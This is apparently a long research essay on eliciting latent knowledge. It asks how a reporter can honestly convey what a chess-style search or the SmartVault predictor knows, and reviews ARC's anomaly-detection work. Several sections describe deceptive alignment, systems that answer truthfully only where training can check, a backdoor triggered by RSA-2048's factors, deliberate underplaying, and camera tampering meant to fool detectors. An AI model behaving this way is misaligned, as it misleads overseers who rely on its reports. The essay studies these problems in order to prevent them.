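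The program's results also depend on the order in which it examines replies. If it had started with the reply to C that scores 2, it would have skipped the other two and established only "at most 2" for C as well. It would still have picked A with a score of 3, but it could not have ranked B against C.

A program can record a bound and an exact value as the same kind of number, which makes the difference easy to lose. Alexander Reinefeld's teaching slides give code in which the function for the opponent's turn keeps the lowest score so far and returns that score once it is at or below alpha. On the tree above, this code returns 2 for both B and C, so a reporter that read only the returned numbers would call the two moves equally good. Chess programs that save results usually label each number as exact, an upper bound or a lower bound, and a reporter needs both the number and its label.

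The search can also produce lower bounds. In a slightly deeper tree from the same slides, the program moves again after the opponent's reply. After one reply to the program's first option, the follow-ups score 2 and 5, so that reply is worth 5. After the other reply, the first follow-up scores 9. The opponent will avoid this reply because the earlier one holds the program to 5, so the program stops examining it and records "at least 9". The first option is therefore worth 5. The opponent can answer the second option with a reply after which the best follow-up scores 4, so the program records "at most 4" for that option and rejects it.

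The program may also skip a position because of a move in a distant part of the tree. A score that it can guarantee with one opening move may let it stop searching a position three moves deep under a different opening move, which Reinefeld calls a deep cut-off. A reporter explaining why the program stopped there has to mention the other opening move.

One might object that the program does know B's exact value, since this value follows from the rules and the evaluation function, which the program has. Paul Christiano's essay *Towards formalizing universality* considers several ways to ascribe beliefs to a computation. For example, one can give a chess program a position, see what move it makes, assume that it is trying to win, and infer what it must believe, such as that Black wins a certain line or that "a pawn is worth 3 tempi" (a tempo is one turn). One can also ask whether the output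 would have been different if the fact had been different. Christiano has no precise definition of a reasonable ascription, but his main requirement is that it should not do the "hard work" itself.

In this example, we can easily check which replies affect the program's output. The program picks A and values it at 3 whatever the skipped replies to B score, so its choice doesn't depend on them. It does depend on the replies to A, since the program would no longer pick A if the second reply scored 1 instead of 12. Someone could work out B's exact value from the rules and the evaluation function, but they would be doing the search that the program skipped. If the program counted as knowing everything that could be worked out this way, then any program with the rules of chess would know who wins with perfect play.

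Even the 3 for A is exact only relative to the scores the evaluation function gives in this tree, and any of those scores could be wrong.

Training could easily teach a reporter to leave out the words "at most". Good programs first try the reply they expect to be strongest, so the reply that causes a cut-off is often the best one. Suppose, for illustration, that this is true of 90% of cut-offs, and that the training labels are exact values from a slower program. A reporter that turns every bound into an exact value will match nine labels in ten, while one that says "at most" will match none unless the loss allows for ranges. The order of the replies is also evidence, so the best honest answer about B might be "at most 2, and probably not much less".

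### Eight hundred simulations

Monte Carlo tree search doesn't normally produce bounds. Its record consists of average scores and counts of simulations. In a common version, a neural network scores the new position at the end of each simulation, and at each position on the way there the program chooses the move with the highest value of

average score + c × prior × √(simulations through this position) / (1 + simulations of this move).

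The prior is the probability that the network assigns to a move before any search, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as the program simulates a move more often, so the program keeps returning to it only if its average value stays high.

Suppose the program has run 800 simulations with these results, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss:

| Move | Simulations | Average score |
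|---|---|---|
| A | 640 | 0.58 |
| B | 120 | 0.49 |
| C | 40 | 0.475 |

The program plays A, which received 80% of the simulations. This figure measures how much of the search went to A, not the probability that A is the best move or that the program will win. The program's own estimate of the result is 0.58. A reporter that answers "80% sure" mistakes the share of simulations for confidence about the game.

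The averages can mislead too. Suppose that 30 of the 40 simulations of C followed a reply that scores 0.6 for the program. The program then found a much stronger reply for the opponent, and the last ten simulations, which followed that reply, scored 0.1. The average is

(30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.475.

A reporter that reads only the totals will report that C is nearly as good as B. But the opponent will choose the stronger reply, which makes C worth about 0.1 on the program's own evidence. The direct translator reads one level deeper in the tree and reports that C probably fails to a particular reply, and that this finding is based on ten simulations. C's average would fall towards 0.1 with more simulations, but the program has already stopped.

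For B, the reporter can give an estimate of 0.49 from 120 simulations, but it has no proof that B is worse than A. Some legal moves may have had no simulations, because the network gave them a low prior. If a person asks what is wrong with one of these moves, an honest reporter can say only that the network rated it poorly and the program never tried it, since any refutation it described would be made up.

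### Four kinds of question

People can ask such a program about the present position, the line it expects, why it rejected a move, and things it never examined, and the answers are in different places.

| Question | Where the answer lies | Honest answer for the small tree |
|---|---|---|
| How does the position stand now? | Board and rules for plain facts, evaluation function for judgements | A description of the board and the function's score for it |
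| What will happen next? | Principal variation, in the search record | A, then the reply that scores 3 |
| Why not B? | Search record for B, together with the score of A | One reply holds B to 2, and A guarantees 3 |
| How good is the second reply to B? | Nowhere in the search record | The program did not examine it |

Questions about the current position most resemble those about the vault. Anyone can see from the board and the rules whether a king is in check. But to judge who stands better, the program relies on an evaluation function that it may have learned from millions of games. The patterns this function scores may not match any human concept. People and the program share the concepts of pieces and legal moves, so ontology mismatch is a problem mainly in the evaluation function.

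The expected line assumes that both sides will play the moves the program rates best. It may be a poor forecast against a beginner who overlooks the strong reply to A, so a reporter should state this assumption. In a Monte Carlo search, the line also gets less reliable as it goes on, because later moves get fewer simulations. The program's own move may have 640 simulations, the reply 300, and the sixth move only four. If a reporter presents all six moves with equal confidence, the listener won't learn that the later ones are less reliable.

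To explain why the program rejected B, a reporter has to compare B with another move. The program has reason to avoid a move worth at most 2 only if it has a better one.

Questions about what the program never examined are hard to label for training. A person who labels answers by looking at the board will always have some opinion about the second reply to B, so they will never write "not examined". The labels have to come from the search record. A programmer can generate them automatically for a hand-written search, but if a network searches inside its own layers, someone has to find the record first.

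The program may also delete the record of its search before anyone asks about it. In the discussion of DanielFilan's challenge, ESRogs imagined a go program that trains for a million years and then plays. A person knows more about go than this program does at the start, but less than it will know later. DanielFilan answered that the task might then be to find out what the program always knows, and to find a quick way to learn everything it knows at a given time. A tree searcher always has its rules and its evaluation function, but it builds the refutation of B for one move and may then delete it. Searching again would roughly double the computation for the move, which is hard to reconcile with ARC's requirement that the system and its reporter together run about as fast as the system alone. Saving the record would avoid the second search but use more memory.

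Another commenter, Nisan, thought the goal was sensible if "know" is meant lazily, so that a question-answering system can explain any game, move, position or principle on request. Nobody could hold all of that knowledge in mind at once. This meaning suits a search record well, but adamShimi replied that someone still has to ask a relevant question. Donald Hobson observed that brute-force minimax is easy to write, but the person who wrote it does not know what moves it will make. Understanding the method completely therefore does not help answer "why not B?".

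Richard Ngo doubted that such simple programs know anything. He defines knowing something as having a mental model that corresponds fairly well to reality and from which one can fairly easily extract the thing known. He would not say that a sorting algorithm knows how to sort, because it is enough to say that it sorts. He might say the same of a hand-written search. Whether or not we say the search knows that B is refuted, the refutation is in its record, and a person may want to hear it.

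### The vault as a game against a burglar

Reporters can also go wrong by taking a fact from the wrong branch. Suppose the SmartVault's program treats the night as a game in which it makes one preparation and the burglar responds.

| Vault's move | Burglar's best reply | At dawn |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the steel door | Tries the handle and leaves | Diamond on the pedestal |
| Set only the alarm | Cuts the wire and takes the diamond | Empty pedestal |
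| Turn on only the floodlights | Swaps the diamond for a fake | Fake on the pedestal |

The program examines all three moves and locks the door. The owner asks whether the real diamond will be on the pedestal at dawn, and the honest answer is yes. But to reject the floodlights, the program had to work out a position with a fake on the pedestal. It may represent that fake just as definitely as it would a fake that was really there. A reporter that looks for this representation will describe that position instead of the coming night, and wrongly tell the owner that the diamond is going to be replaced.

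False alarms would make this reporter useless for choosing between plans. A careful program considers theft whichever plan it chooses, so the reporter would warn of theft every time. The same mistake can also hide a real theft. Suppose a burglar who plays well can steal the diamond despite any preparation, but in one branch he trips the alarm by mistake and runs. If the reporter picks up this branch, it will indicate that the diamond is safe.

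The reporter therefore has to attach every fact to the moves that lead to it. The program has worked out that if the vault turns on only the floodlights and the burglar makes the swap, there will be a fake on the pedestal. In the SmartVault's Bayes net, the probability of a swap shows how seriously to take that possibility. The tree has no such probability for the floodlights, because the program itself decides whether to turn them on. The conditional fact can still belong in a complete answer. If the owner plans to overrule the program and leave the steel door open for a delivery, they need to know about the swap.

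Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty in an aside on counterfactuals. An approach they favour for dealing with subtle manipulation requires an AI to say how the future could have gone differently. They think this is relatively easy if the AI chooses by predicting the consequences of many actions, but much harder if it is reasoning about other agents who are weighing several options. A game tree avoids some of this difficulty because the program lists the opponent's options as well as its own.

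But Christiano and colleagues suspect that an AI may often reason abstractly about an adversary without considering any specific action the adversary might take. A chess program's evaluation function can similarly give an exposed king a low score before the search has found an attack. If the vault's program scores an open skylight this way, no branch of its tree includes a burglar climbing through the skylight. An honest reporter can then say that the program rates the skylight as dangerous, but it can't describe a break-in.

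### What a strong annotator would say

For a game-playing program, the human simulator gives the answers of a strong annotator, such as a grandmaster who writes comments on games. Such an annotator is right about most positions, so most labels fit both the simulator and the direct translator.

The two reporters give different answers when a move's refutation lies further ahead than annotators can see. Suppose a move wins a pawn at once but loses a rook 15 turns later, and annotators reliably see eight turns ahead. The program has searched the line to its end, so it rejects the move. The direct translator reports that the move loses a rook, while the human simulator reports that it wins a pawn. If this position gets into the training data, annotators will mislabel it and training will favour the simulator, as it would if they mislabelled a swap in the vault.

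The simulator can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. The annotator might dislike the same move because it exposes the king, while the program rejected it because of the rook. Both reporters would then call the move bad, but the simulator would cite the exposed king, and an annotator grading the explanations would find that one more natural. Agreement about which moves are bad is therefore weak evidence that a reporter gives the program's reasons.

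Games offer a remedy that the vault didn't, because the program can show the annotator its line of moves. The annotator can play the line out on a board and see how the rook is lost, without having to understand an unfamiliar concept, as the attack that relied on transistors required. But a single line shows only that the move can go wrong. The annotator may suspect that the player who loses the rook had a better move partway through, and the program then has to show more lines to address that suspicion.

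The program's search depth is also limited, and sometimes the annotator sees further. Suppose a black pawn attacks a white bishop whose only retreat is to a square where another pawn will trap it. The bishop is lost whatever White does. A program that looks only a few turns ahead may choose to attack a black knight with a pawn. Black has to use a turn to respond, so the capture of the bishop now falls just beyond the last position the program examines. The program's score for White goes up although the bishop is still lost, an error programmers call the horizon effect.

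The direct translator would report that the bishop survives. This is honest, because the program's record doesn't contain the loss, but it is false. The human simulator would correctly say that the bishop is doomed. The direct translator could give a better answer, still within what the program knows, by adding how far the program searched, for example "the bishop survives for the next two turns, and the program searched no further".

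### How long a full justification is

Proving that the small tree has a value of 3 takes two arguments. The program can get at least 3 because the replies to A score 3, 12 and 8. It can get no more than 3 because A, B and C each have a reply that holds it to 3 or less, and these score 3, 2 and 2. The reply to A that scores 3 appears in both arguments, so the proof needs five of the nine end positions. The program examined seven because it looked at the other two replies to C before the one that scores 2.

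Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, analysed this minimum for trees with the same number of moves at every turn. With w moves a turn and d turns, the smallest number of end positions that can prove the exact value is

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. Thirty moves a turn is roughly what a chess player has. Over six turns, three for each side, there are 30⁶ = 729,000,000 end positions, and the proof needs at least 27,000 + 27,000 − 1 = 53,999 of them.

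Each 27,000 is the number of final positions needed for one of two proofs. To prove that the program can get at least some score v, we need to consider only one move at each of its turns but all 30 replies at each of the opponent's three turns, which gives 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 positions. To prove that it cannot get more than v, we need to consider only one reply at each of the opponent's turns but all 30 moves at each of the program's three turns. The two sets of positions share only the end of the principal variation.

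The same counting applies to smaller claims, including the reason for rejecting a single move. After B, the opponent has three turns left and the program has two. Rejecting B requires only one good reply at each of the opponent's turns, but those replies must cover every move the program could make. That leaves 30 × 30 = 900 continuations to check.

| Claim | End positions needed |
|---|---|
| B is worth no more than v | 900 |
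| A is worth at least v | 27,000 |
| No first move is worth more than v | 27,000 |
| A is at least as good as every other move | 53,100 |
| The position is worth exactly v | 53,999 |
| All end positions in the tree | 729,000,000 |

Of the 53,100 positions, 27,000 are for A and 900 are for each of the other 29 moves. A person spending ten seconds on each position would need two and a half hours to check why B is no good, and 75 hours to check that A is worth at least v. Over ten turns, the proof of an exact value grows to 48,599,999 positions. Real games differ from these regular trees because the number of moves varies and different orders of moves often lead to the same position, which can shorten the proof. The proof also assumes that the scores at the end positions are correct, so someone who distrusts the evaluation function would still have to check it.

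### What a short answer may leave out

A person can use only a tiny part of such a certificate, so any practical answer leaves most of it out. "B fails because the knight check holds it below A" omits the 900 positions that support it, but it is still honest if the program did establish this. It would be dishonest if the program had skipped B because of a low prior, or if the check were just one line that went badly and White had an escape. Two AI debaters might avoid the limit on how much a person can use by arguing about one line at a time, as a later section discusses.

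People leave out the same things when they explain their own moves. A player who finds one crushing reply to a move stops looking at the others and usually gives that reply as the whole reason for rejecting the move. The ChessProgramming.org page *Alpha Beta* quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought that alpha-beta pruning characterises human play, though early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, had not noticed it. According to Reinefeld's history of the method, McCarthy was the first to see, in 1956, that a program does not have to examine every branch.

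The answer can also leave out the opponent's weaker replies, such as those to A that score 12 and 8, unless the listener expects a weak opponent. It has to include "at most" with a bound that the listener would otherwise take for an exact value, and the depth of the search if the listener will treat the answer as a guarantee.

Whether an answer is complete depends on where the listener would go wrong without it. Suppose a good player would misjudge only ten of B's 900 end positions. An answer that covered those ten might be enough to give the player the right view of B, while one that covered a hundred positions chosen at random might not. The length of a complete answer therefore depends on the listener as well as the tree.

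This makes the reporter's job harder in one respect, because it needs a model of how the listener judges positions to find the ten. A human simulator relies on the same kind of model, and the AI critic that Christiano and colleagues suggest for catching labellers' mistakes would need one too. They think the critic's task should be relatively easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what is true and what the human will conclude. A reporter for a game-playing program could use these predictions to choose which lines to show, but it would have to take the values of those lines from the program's search.

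### Whether reasoning needs a technique of its own

Christiano and colleagues claim that ordinary reasoning needs no special technique because it resembles inference in a Bayes net. For simplicity, they suggest imagining a predictor that lists every possible world and computes the probability of each. They consider an approximate method more realistic, and they compare a logical deduction to one update in such a method.

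They use "inference" broadly enough to include deduction from premises in first-order logic. An earlier version of their report discussed a much wider range of predictors, including some that made deductions in propositional logic, the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not". As far as they could tell, none of these predictors changed the situation qualitatively. They accept that every predictor they discuss does a kind of optimisation during inference, but they want to treat optimisation separately when it itself requires someone to elicit latent knowledge, presumably because it creates new models that may be opaque.

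The game tree supports their claim more than one might expect. Many approximate inference methods work by sampling possible worlds one after another, and the diamond may be gone in one sample and present in the next. A reporter that treated a single sample as the truth would make the same mistake as the one that announced a swap from the floodlights branch. Ordinary inference therefore also involves situations that never occur, and a direct translator has to combine them properly before it reports anything. It averages over samples, whereas for a game tree it uses a different but equally short rule, taking the maximum at the program's turns and the minimum at the opponent's.

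The length of a full justification is not an objection to the claim either, because Christiano and colleagues ask the reporter only to pass on the predictor's conclusion. When the SmartVault's predictor gives a 10% chance that the diamond is still there, that figure may depend on a calculation too large for any person to check.

A more serious difficulty is that the direct translator they describe starts from a finished joint distribution, and an approximate method may stop before it has one. A sampler might never construct a world in which a fault in the transistors corrupts the camera, just as alpha-beta skips two replies to B. In either case, finding no problem does not show that none exists, so the reporter needs information about how far the search went as well as its result. The comparison with approximate inference may therefore be correct, but the Bayes-net case does not settle how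 to report an unfinished inference.

People also ask the two systems different questions. The owner of the vault wants to know about one actual night, so the reporter can discard the samples once it has a probability. A chess player wants to know why B fails, and the answer is in one of the branches the program rejected. A complete answer may also have to mention what the program never looked at because of the rules of thumb that guide its search.

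*Towards formalizing universality* works through a case in which an overseer does follow a system's reasoning. The overseer is an idealised team of people who can split a question into parts. The system has searched for a program that correctly answers past questions, and the program it found works by a short series of deductions from the facts in front of it and some axioms. One axiom might be that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions and confirm that the axioms make the past observations likely. By Bayes' rule,

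P(axioms | observations) ∝ P(observations | axioms) × P(axioms),

so the success of the axioms is evidence that they are true. The overseer can then repeat the deductions on a new question and reach the same beliefs as the program.

In chess, the evaluation function's rules of thumb would take the place of the axioms, and the overseer could test them against the results of past games. But the method relies on the series of deductions being short. A program that searches six turns ahead has to establish that there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on. This proof branches instead of following one chain of deductions, and even the smallest proof of the exact value ends in 53,999 positions. The overseer might be unable to repeat the search even after learning to trust every step of the method.

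By ARC's criterion, ordinary tree search does not need separate treatment. The rules and the evaluation function stay fixed during the search, which adds only positions, scores and counts whose meaning the programmer already knows. The running averages in a Monte Carlo search change with experience, but each is still the average score of a particular move. By the same criterion, a program that retrained its evaluation function while considering a move would need separate treatment, because nobody would have fixed the meaning of the new weights in advance, and a reporter trained on the old function might misread them.

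## A predictor that trains or consults a model of its own

In an appendix on learned optimizers, Christiano and colleagues discuss predictors that build or use models of their own, like a chess program that retrains itself in the middle of a move. In 2021 they had very little idea how much harder such predictors would make the problem. They thought handling them might be straightforward once someone can match a predictor's concepts to human ones, or might be most of the difficulty. They set this case aside because they expected any solution to build on one for simpler predictors.

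A predictor may train a small model while it works on a single input, or it may consult a model to decide what to compute next. Both are inner models, and either may hold knowledge that the predictor's output leaves out. The two cases probably need the same treatment, but it is not yet clear how to unify them.

### A model trained for one night

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault has just bought a kind of cleaning robot that the predictor has never encountered. The predictor fits a small model to three hours of camera footage of the robot at work, then uses it to forecast what the robot will do under a proposed plan. It does this because a special-purpose model runs faster than a general simulation of the room. One node of the small model, number 7, is on whenever the robot has something in its closed tray. The predictor needs this node because a loaded robot turns more slowly, which shows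 on camera. Under the plan, node 7 turns on as the robot passes the pedestal. The robot has taken the diamond, and the vault lowers a glass copy into its place between two frames of video.

During training, the outer reporter learned what the predictor's permanent nodes stand for. It can't have learned this for node 7, which did not exist until the predictor fitted its model. On another night the predictor might model a new lock, and node 7 would then track a bolt. The outer reporter therefore has to work out what the inner nodes mean for each input, which amounts to training an inner reporter each time. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a predictor already solves a learning problem for every input. If training a reporter takes little extra time compared with training a predictor, training the inner reporter won't slow the predictor down much either.

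The inner reporter can learn from parts of the footage where anyone could see the robot pick something up. An inner direct translator answers from node 7, while an inner human simulator works out what a person watching would say. The two agree on all of these examples, but under the proposed plan the translator reports that the robot has the diamond, and the simulator reports that the diamond is on the pedestal.

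The outer reporter's training may well lead to the simulator. Developers use a special method to train an honest outer reporter because they have thought about the difference between translating and simulating. But the outer reporter only has to get a low loss on questions that people can answer, and an inner reporter trained without a special method is good enough for those. Christiano and colleagues call the result a meta-human-simulator. It uses gradient descent to find an inner reporter that answers as a human would, then passes on the answers. It could translate every permanent node correctly and still miss the theft. If the developers' method relies on human effort, the outer reporter would also have to learn enough about people to do without their help, since it can't call them in while it answers.

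An honest answer about this plan is that the diamond will probably be gone. A complete answer also includes the copy, and probably the fact that the forecast depends on a model fitted to only three hours of footage. An owner who knew this might watch the robot for another day before deciding.

### A model that chooses the next step of thought

In the second case, the predictor has a scratchpad, which Christiano and colleagues say one could picture as pen and paper or an external calculating device. The inner model forecasts which steps on the scratchpad would lead to an accurate prediction of the video, and the predictor takes those steps. The predictor plans much as a chess program does, except that its moves are steps in its own reasoning.

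Suppose the inner model contains the fact that thieves can take over robots of this make by radio, and therefore rates a calculation of the robot's route as worth doing. The predictor does the calculation on the scratchpad and finds that the robot will reach the pedestal at 2:14. The scratchpad now contains the time of the theft but need not include the fact about the radio, while the inner model need not contain the time, because it only had to predict that the calculation would be useful. A reporter that reads only one of the two will miss something the owner would want to know.

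The scratchpad may also be hard to read. The predictor could use it to run an algorithm, such as a learning procedure or even a newly designed AI, that builds up its own latent knowledge. Eliciting what the whole predictor knows then requires solving two smaller versions of the same problem, one for the inner model and one for the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic AI to contain many inner models in a "complicated and fuzzy mess". They see no particular reason this would make the problem impossible, but they would handle the simple cases first.

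### Three tentative remedies

Imitative generalization searches for changes to the human model that lead people to better forecasts, and it could let people work on the inner problem themselves. For the robot, training would produce a way to identify the inner learner and show people where it is. People would then apply their elicitation method to the inner learner, use the results to answer questions they otherwise couldn't, and train the outer reporter on those answers. The hope is that finding the inner learner is easier than training a good inner reporter, since that training requires finding the inner learner anyway.

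For the scratchpad, gradient descent would learn the inner model directly, in a form people can use, instead of learning a larger system that contains it. This assumes that the inner model is simpler than the larger system, which is plausible because a description of the larger system has to include the inner model. It also assumes that people can use the inner model as effectively as the predictor did. Christiano and colleagues hope to make this possible with iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from AI systems trained to imitate earlier rounds of the process. They note that training would then shape the inner model for a new objective, but they think their statement of the problem still applies.

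Another remedy is to ask the predictor for a certificate, by which Christiano and colleagues mean evidence that an answer came from a trustworthy kind of function. This is a looser requirement than proving a game tree's score. If f is the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well, that is some reason to trust f(Q) on a new question Q. In the robot example, the predictor could search for the fastest inner reporter that correctly reports when the robot visibly picked something up, and include the result in its certificate. The rest of the evidence would come from the outer training. With the scratchpad, a system that had to produce a good certificate might first have to elicit what its own inner model knows.

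Christiano and colleagues consider this plausible but see "huge questions and uncertainties". One difficulty is that the certificate is only as good as the property it certifies. In their own counterexample of the careful robber, the fastest reporter sometimes took a shortcut by using what a human would believe.

The last remedy is to do nothing extra and hope that the outer method also works on the inner model. Christiano and colleagues call a method reflective if it does. For example, a rule that favours reporters which read the earliest useful part of the predictor might also favour inner reporters which read the earliest useful part of the inner model. They doubt that this rule would, because searching for an inner reporter takes far more computation than producing its final answer, so reading an early value saves almost none of the total computation. They don't find it especially plausible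 that any of their other methods are reflective either. They expect to first find a method that matches concepts, then check whether it is reflective.

They are more sceptical of doing nothing in the scratchpad case, where the predictor reasons about how to get a low loss.

### Answering well only where training could check

Such a system probably knows whether an input could plausibly appear in its training set. If the input could not, nothing the system does with it will affect the loss, so a system that reasons its way to a low loss has no incentive to answer truthfully on that input. Developers can only label nights that people understand, so training leaves out inputs like the swap with the robot.

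*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a broader version of this worry. Training may produce an optimiser whose goal differs from the one its developers trained for. If the system understands that poor performance would lead the developers to modify it, it has a reason to perform well until that threat has passed, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. The worry that Christiano and colleagues raise requires fewer assumptions, since a system whose only goal is to minimise its training loss could also give bad answers once the loss no longer applies.

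Adding more training examples can't fully solve this. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) mentions a system that behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers can't write a test that triggers this behaviour without knowing the factors, but the system can recognise them by multiplying them together and checking the result.

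Christiano and colleagues suggest that their techniques may already be close to matching the concepts of simple predictors, and that most of the remaining trouble is best seen as this kind of learned optimization.

### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

All three remedies still depend on a reporter finding out what the inner nodes mean. ARC's later approach tries to avoid this by checking whether a prediction came about for its usual reason. Paul Christiano proposed it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022, building on the idea of examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. By then ARC was working on this approach almost exclusively.

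The method starts with nights on which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it so often forecasts an unchanging diamond. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. On a new night, a detector checks whether that explanation still accounts for the forecast. If a thief swaps the diamond between two frames, the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails. It fails even if the copy is identical atom for atom, because the usual explanation relies on atoms staying in place under small disturbances, and here the thief replaced them.

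This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a strange-looking night may still lead to an ordinary forecast by the ordinary route, and an ordinary-looking night may not. It also seems promising for inner models, because nobody has to know that node 7 tracks the contents of the tray as long as the method can detect that the forecast no longer depends on the diamond staying put.

A real network will have many reasons for the same forecast, and a few bad ones may appear in the training set. To allow for these, Christiano chooses a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases is "plausibly good". For a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the forecast least and raises an alarm if that set fails to explain it.

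Suppose that in training the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (95% of cases), because the steel door stops a thief (4.99%), or because someone has tampered with the camera (0.01%). Let ε be 0.1%. A plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can leave out the tampering.

| Why the diamond appears safe tonight | Can a plausibly good set leave this reason out? | Alarm |
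|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | No | No |
| The steel door stops a thief | No | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera | Yes | Yes |
| A new kind of trap stops a thief | Yes, training had no such case | Yes |

The last row is a false alarm, the kind of error Christiano regards as more severe. A detector that distinguishes reasons well enough to catch tampering may also flag a new and clever defence. Commenting on Christiano's post, Vaniver thought that in the typical important case, we want the AI to do things for unusual reasons.

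Christiano's suggested fix uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. A door, a trap and an absence of thieves all affect both sensors by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to tamper with the camera and the plate separately. The detector therefore searches for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading tonight but explains as little as possible of their agreement. If a thief has tampered, the explanation can include the thief's effect on each sensor without including the thief as their common cause, so the agreement goes unexplained. With the new trap, the explanation has to include the trap's effect on the diamond's safety, or it could not account for either reading. It already includes the link from the diamond's safety to the sensors' agreement, because that link explains the training cases. The agreement is then explained, and the detector raises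 no alarm. Christiano thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but mostly put it aside until ARC knew what its explanations would look like.

### What ARC's researchers have reported since

The approach requires a definition of "explanation", a way to find explanations, and a way to check whether one applies to a given case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there is no simple argument for why it should be feasible.

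In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal: estimating how often a network does something, such as cause a catastrophe, at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the chance of each condition separately and multiply the three, which would take about three million runs.

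ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some method can estimate any network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling in the same time, given a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the network's own description. In the time it takes to run the network m times, the method should achieve an average squared error no greater than the variance of the output divided by m, which is the error from m random samples. The method must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC can't yet define precisely. It may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, it outputs 1 on all hundred that have been examined, and the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. A mechanistic estimate would then be 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1.

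At the time of that report, ARC believed it had a working method for deep networks with random weights, though it was still checking the proof. It had partial results for two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. Both results are far from covering a predictor that trains models of its own. The plan still used anomaly detection to catch outputs that fool the catastrophe detector. Developers would train the system to reduce the chance that either detector raises an alarm.

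By 2026 it had become optional. Michael Winer of ARC, speaking only for himself, describes it as mostly set aside for now. Nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he says that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. He doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues are still optimistic. Experimental results are also mixed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that read a model's internal features. They separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none did so across all models and tasks.

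David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. ARC has pointed readers to his posts. He expects false alarms to be constant, perhaps whenever a thief brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. He admits this is hard to argue about when nobody has a working algorithm. In a reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another ARC researcher counted false alarms among the objections that worried him most.

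Matolcsi also describes a later proposal that relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI carries out only half of an honest defence, the thief may get the diamond, but the sensors will all show that it is gone. If the AI carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. One could therefore use the predictor to work out what would happen if only parts of a plan were carried out, and look for conflicting sensor readings. But if a thief is attacking the cameras and an honest AI is defending them, half a defence also produces conflicting readings. Matolcsi knew of no solution to this.

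### Whether a searching system has a usual reason

A diamond stays unchanged for much the same reason on most nights, but a chess program's reason for a move can be different in every position, because it depends on which lines the program searched and how they ended.

If each refutation counts as a separate reason, the detector will flag everything. Suppose the training set has 100,000 positions, each with its own reason. With ε at 0.1%, a plausibly good set can leave out any 100 of them, including the one that applies to the position being checked. Christiano foresaw this problem for a forecast with a billion equally common causes, and thought a small enough ε would make it manageable. A smaller ε would help with positions in the training set, but not with a new position whose reason never appeared there.

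A broader description of the reason is that the program scored the ends of many lines and chose the move with the best guaranteed result. This description fits every position, and a detector could use it to catch a move that came from a fault or a stored table instead of the search. But the detector could not use it to distinguish a sound sacrifice from one that the evaluation function scores too highly, because the program arrives at both in the same way.

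Matolcsi raises a similar doubt about Christiano's hope that a betrayal by a deceptively aligned system would count as an anomaly. Christiano's reasoning is that in training the system's answers vary with its beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in a betrayal they vary with its strategy. Matolcsi objects that a system that always does whatever best helps it gain power would behave well in training and later betray its developers for the same reason. He also considers an easier problem, in which developers have a slow system they trust and want to detect when a fast one departs from it. If the fast system is a strong chess network and the slow one is a full minimax search, the two will often choose the same moves. Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of the search, either to explain this agreement or to catch the network deliberately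 playing badly.

The approach seems better suited to the forecasts that a search relies on than to the choice it makes. When the SmartVault's planner picks the plan with the glass copy, it does so for the usual reason, which is that the plan had the best forecast. The anomaly is in why the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and ARC would look for it there. In chess, the corresponding target is the evaluation function. A detector might flag a position that scored highly for an odd reason, although the "usual" reasons would have to cover thousands of patterns.

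ARC now plans to explain the whole computation instead of one regularity at a time. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote in a reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the group had once been prepared to accept facts like "a queen is worth 9 pawns" as unexplained regularities. This was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then be accepted in the same way. ARC now wants to derive from a program's workings how much less likely it is to win after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. That result would cover many games, but a player who asks why a particular move fails still needs the line that refutes it. An anomaly detector doesn't provide that line, even when it works. It can warn the owner of the vault not to trust a picture, which may be enough to reject the plan, but a complete answer requires another method.

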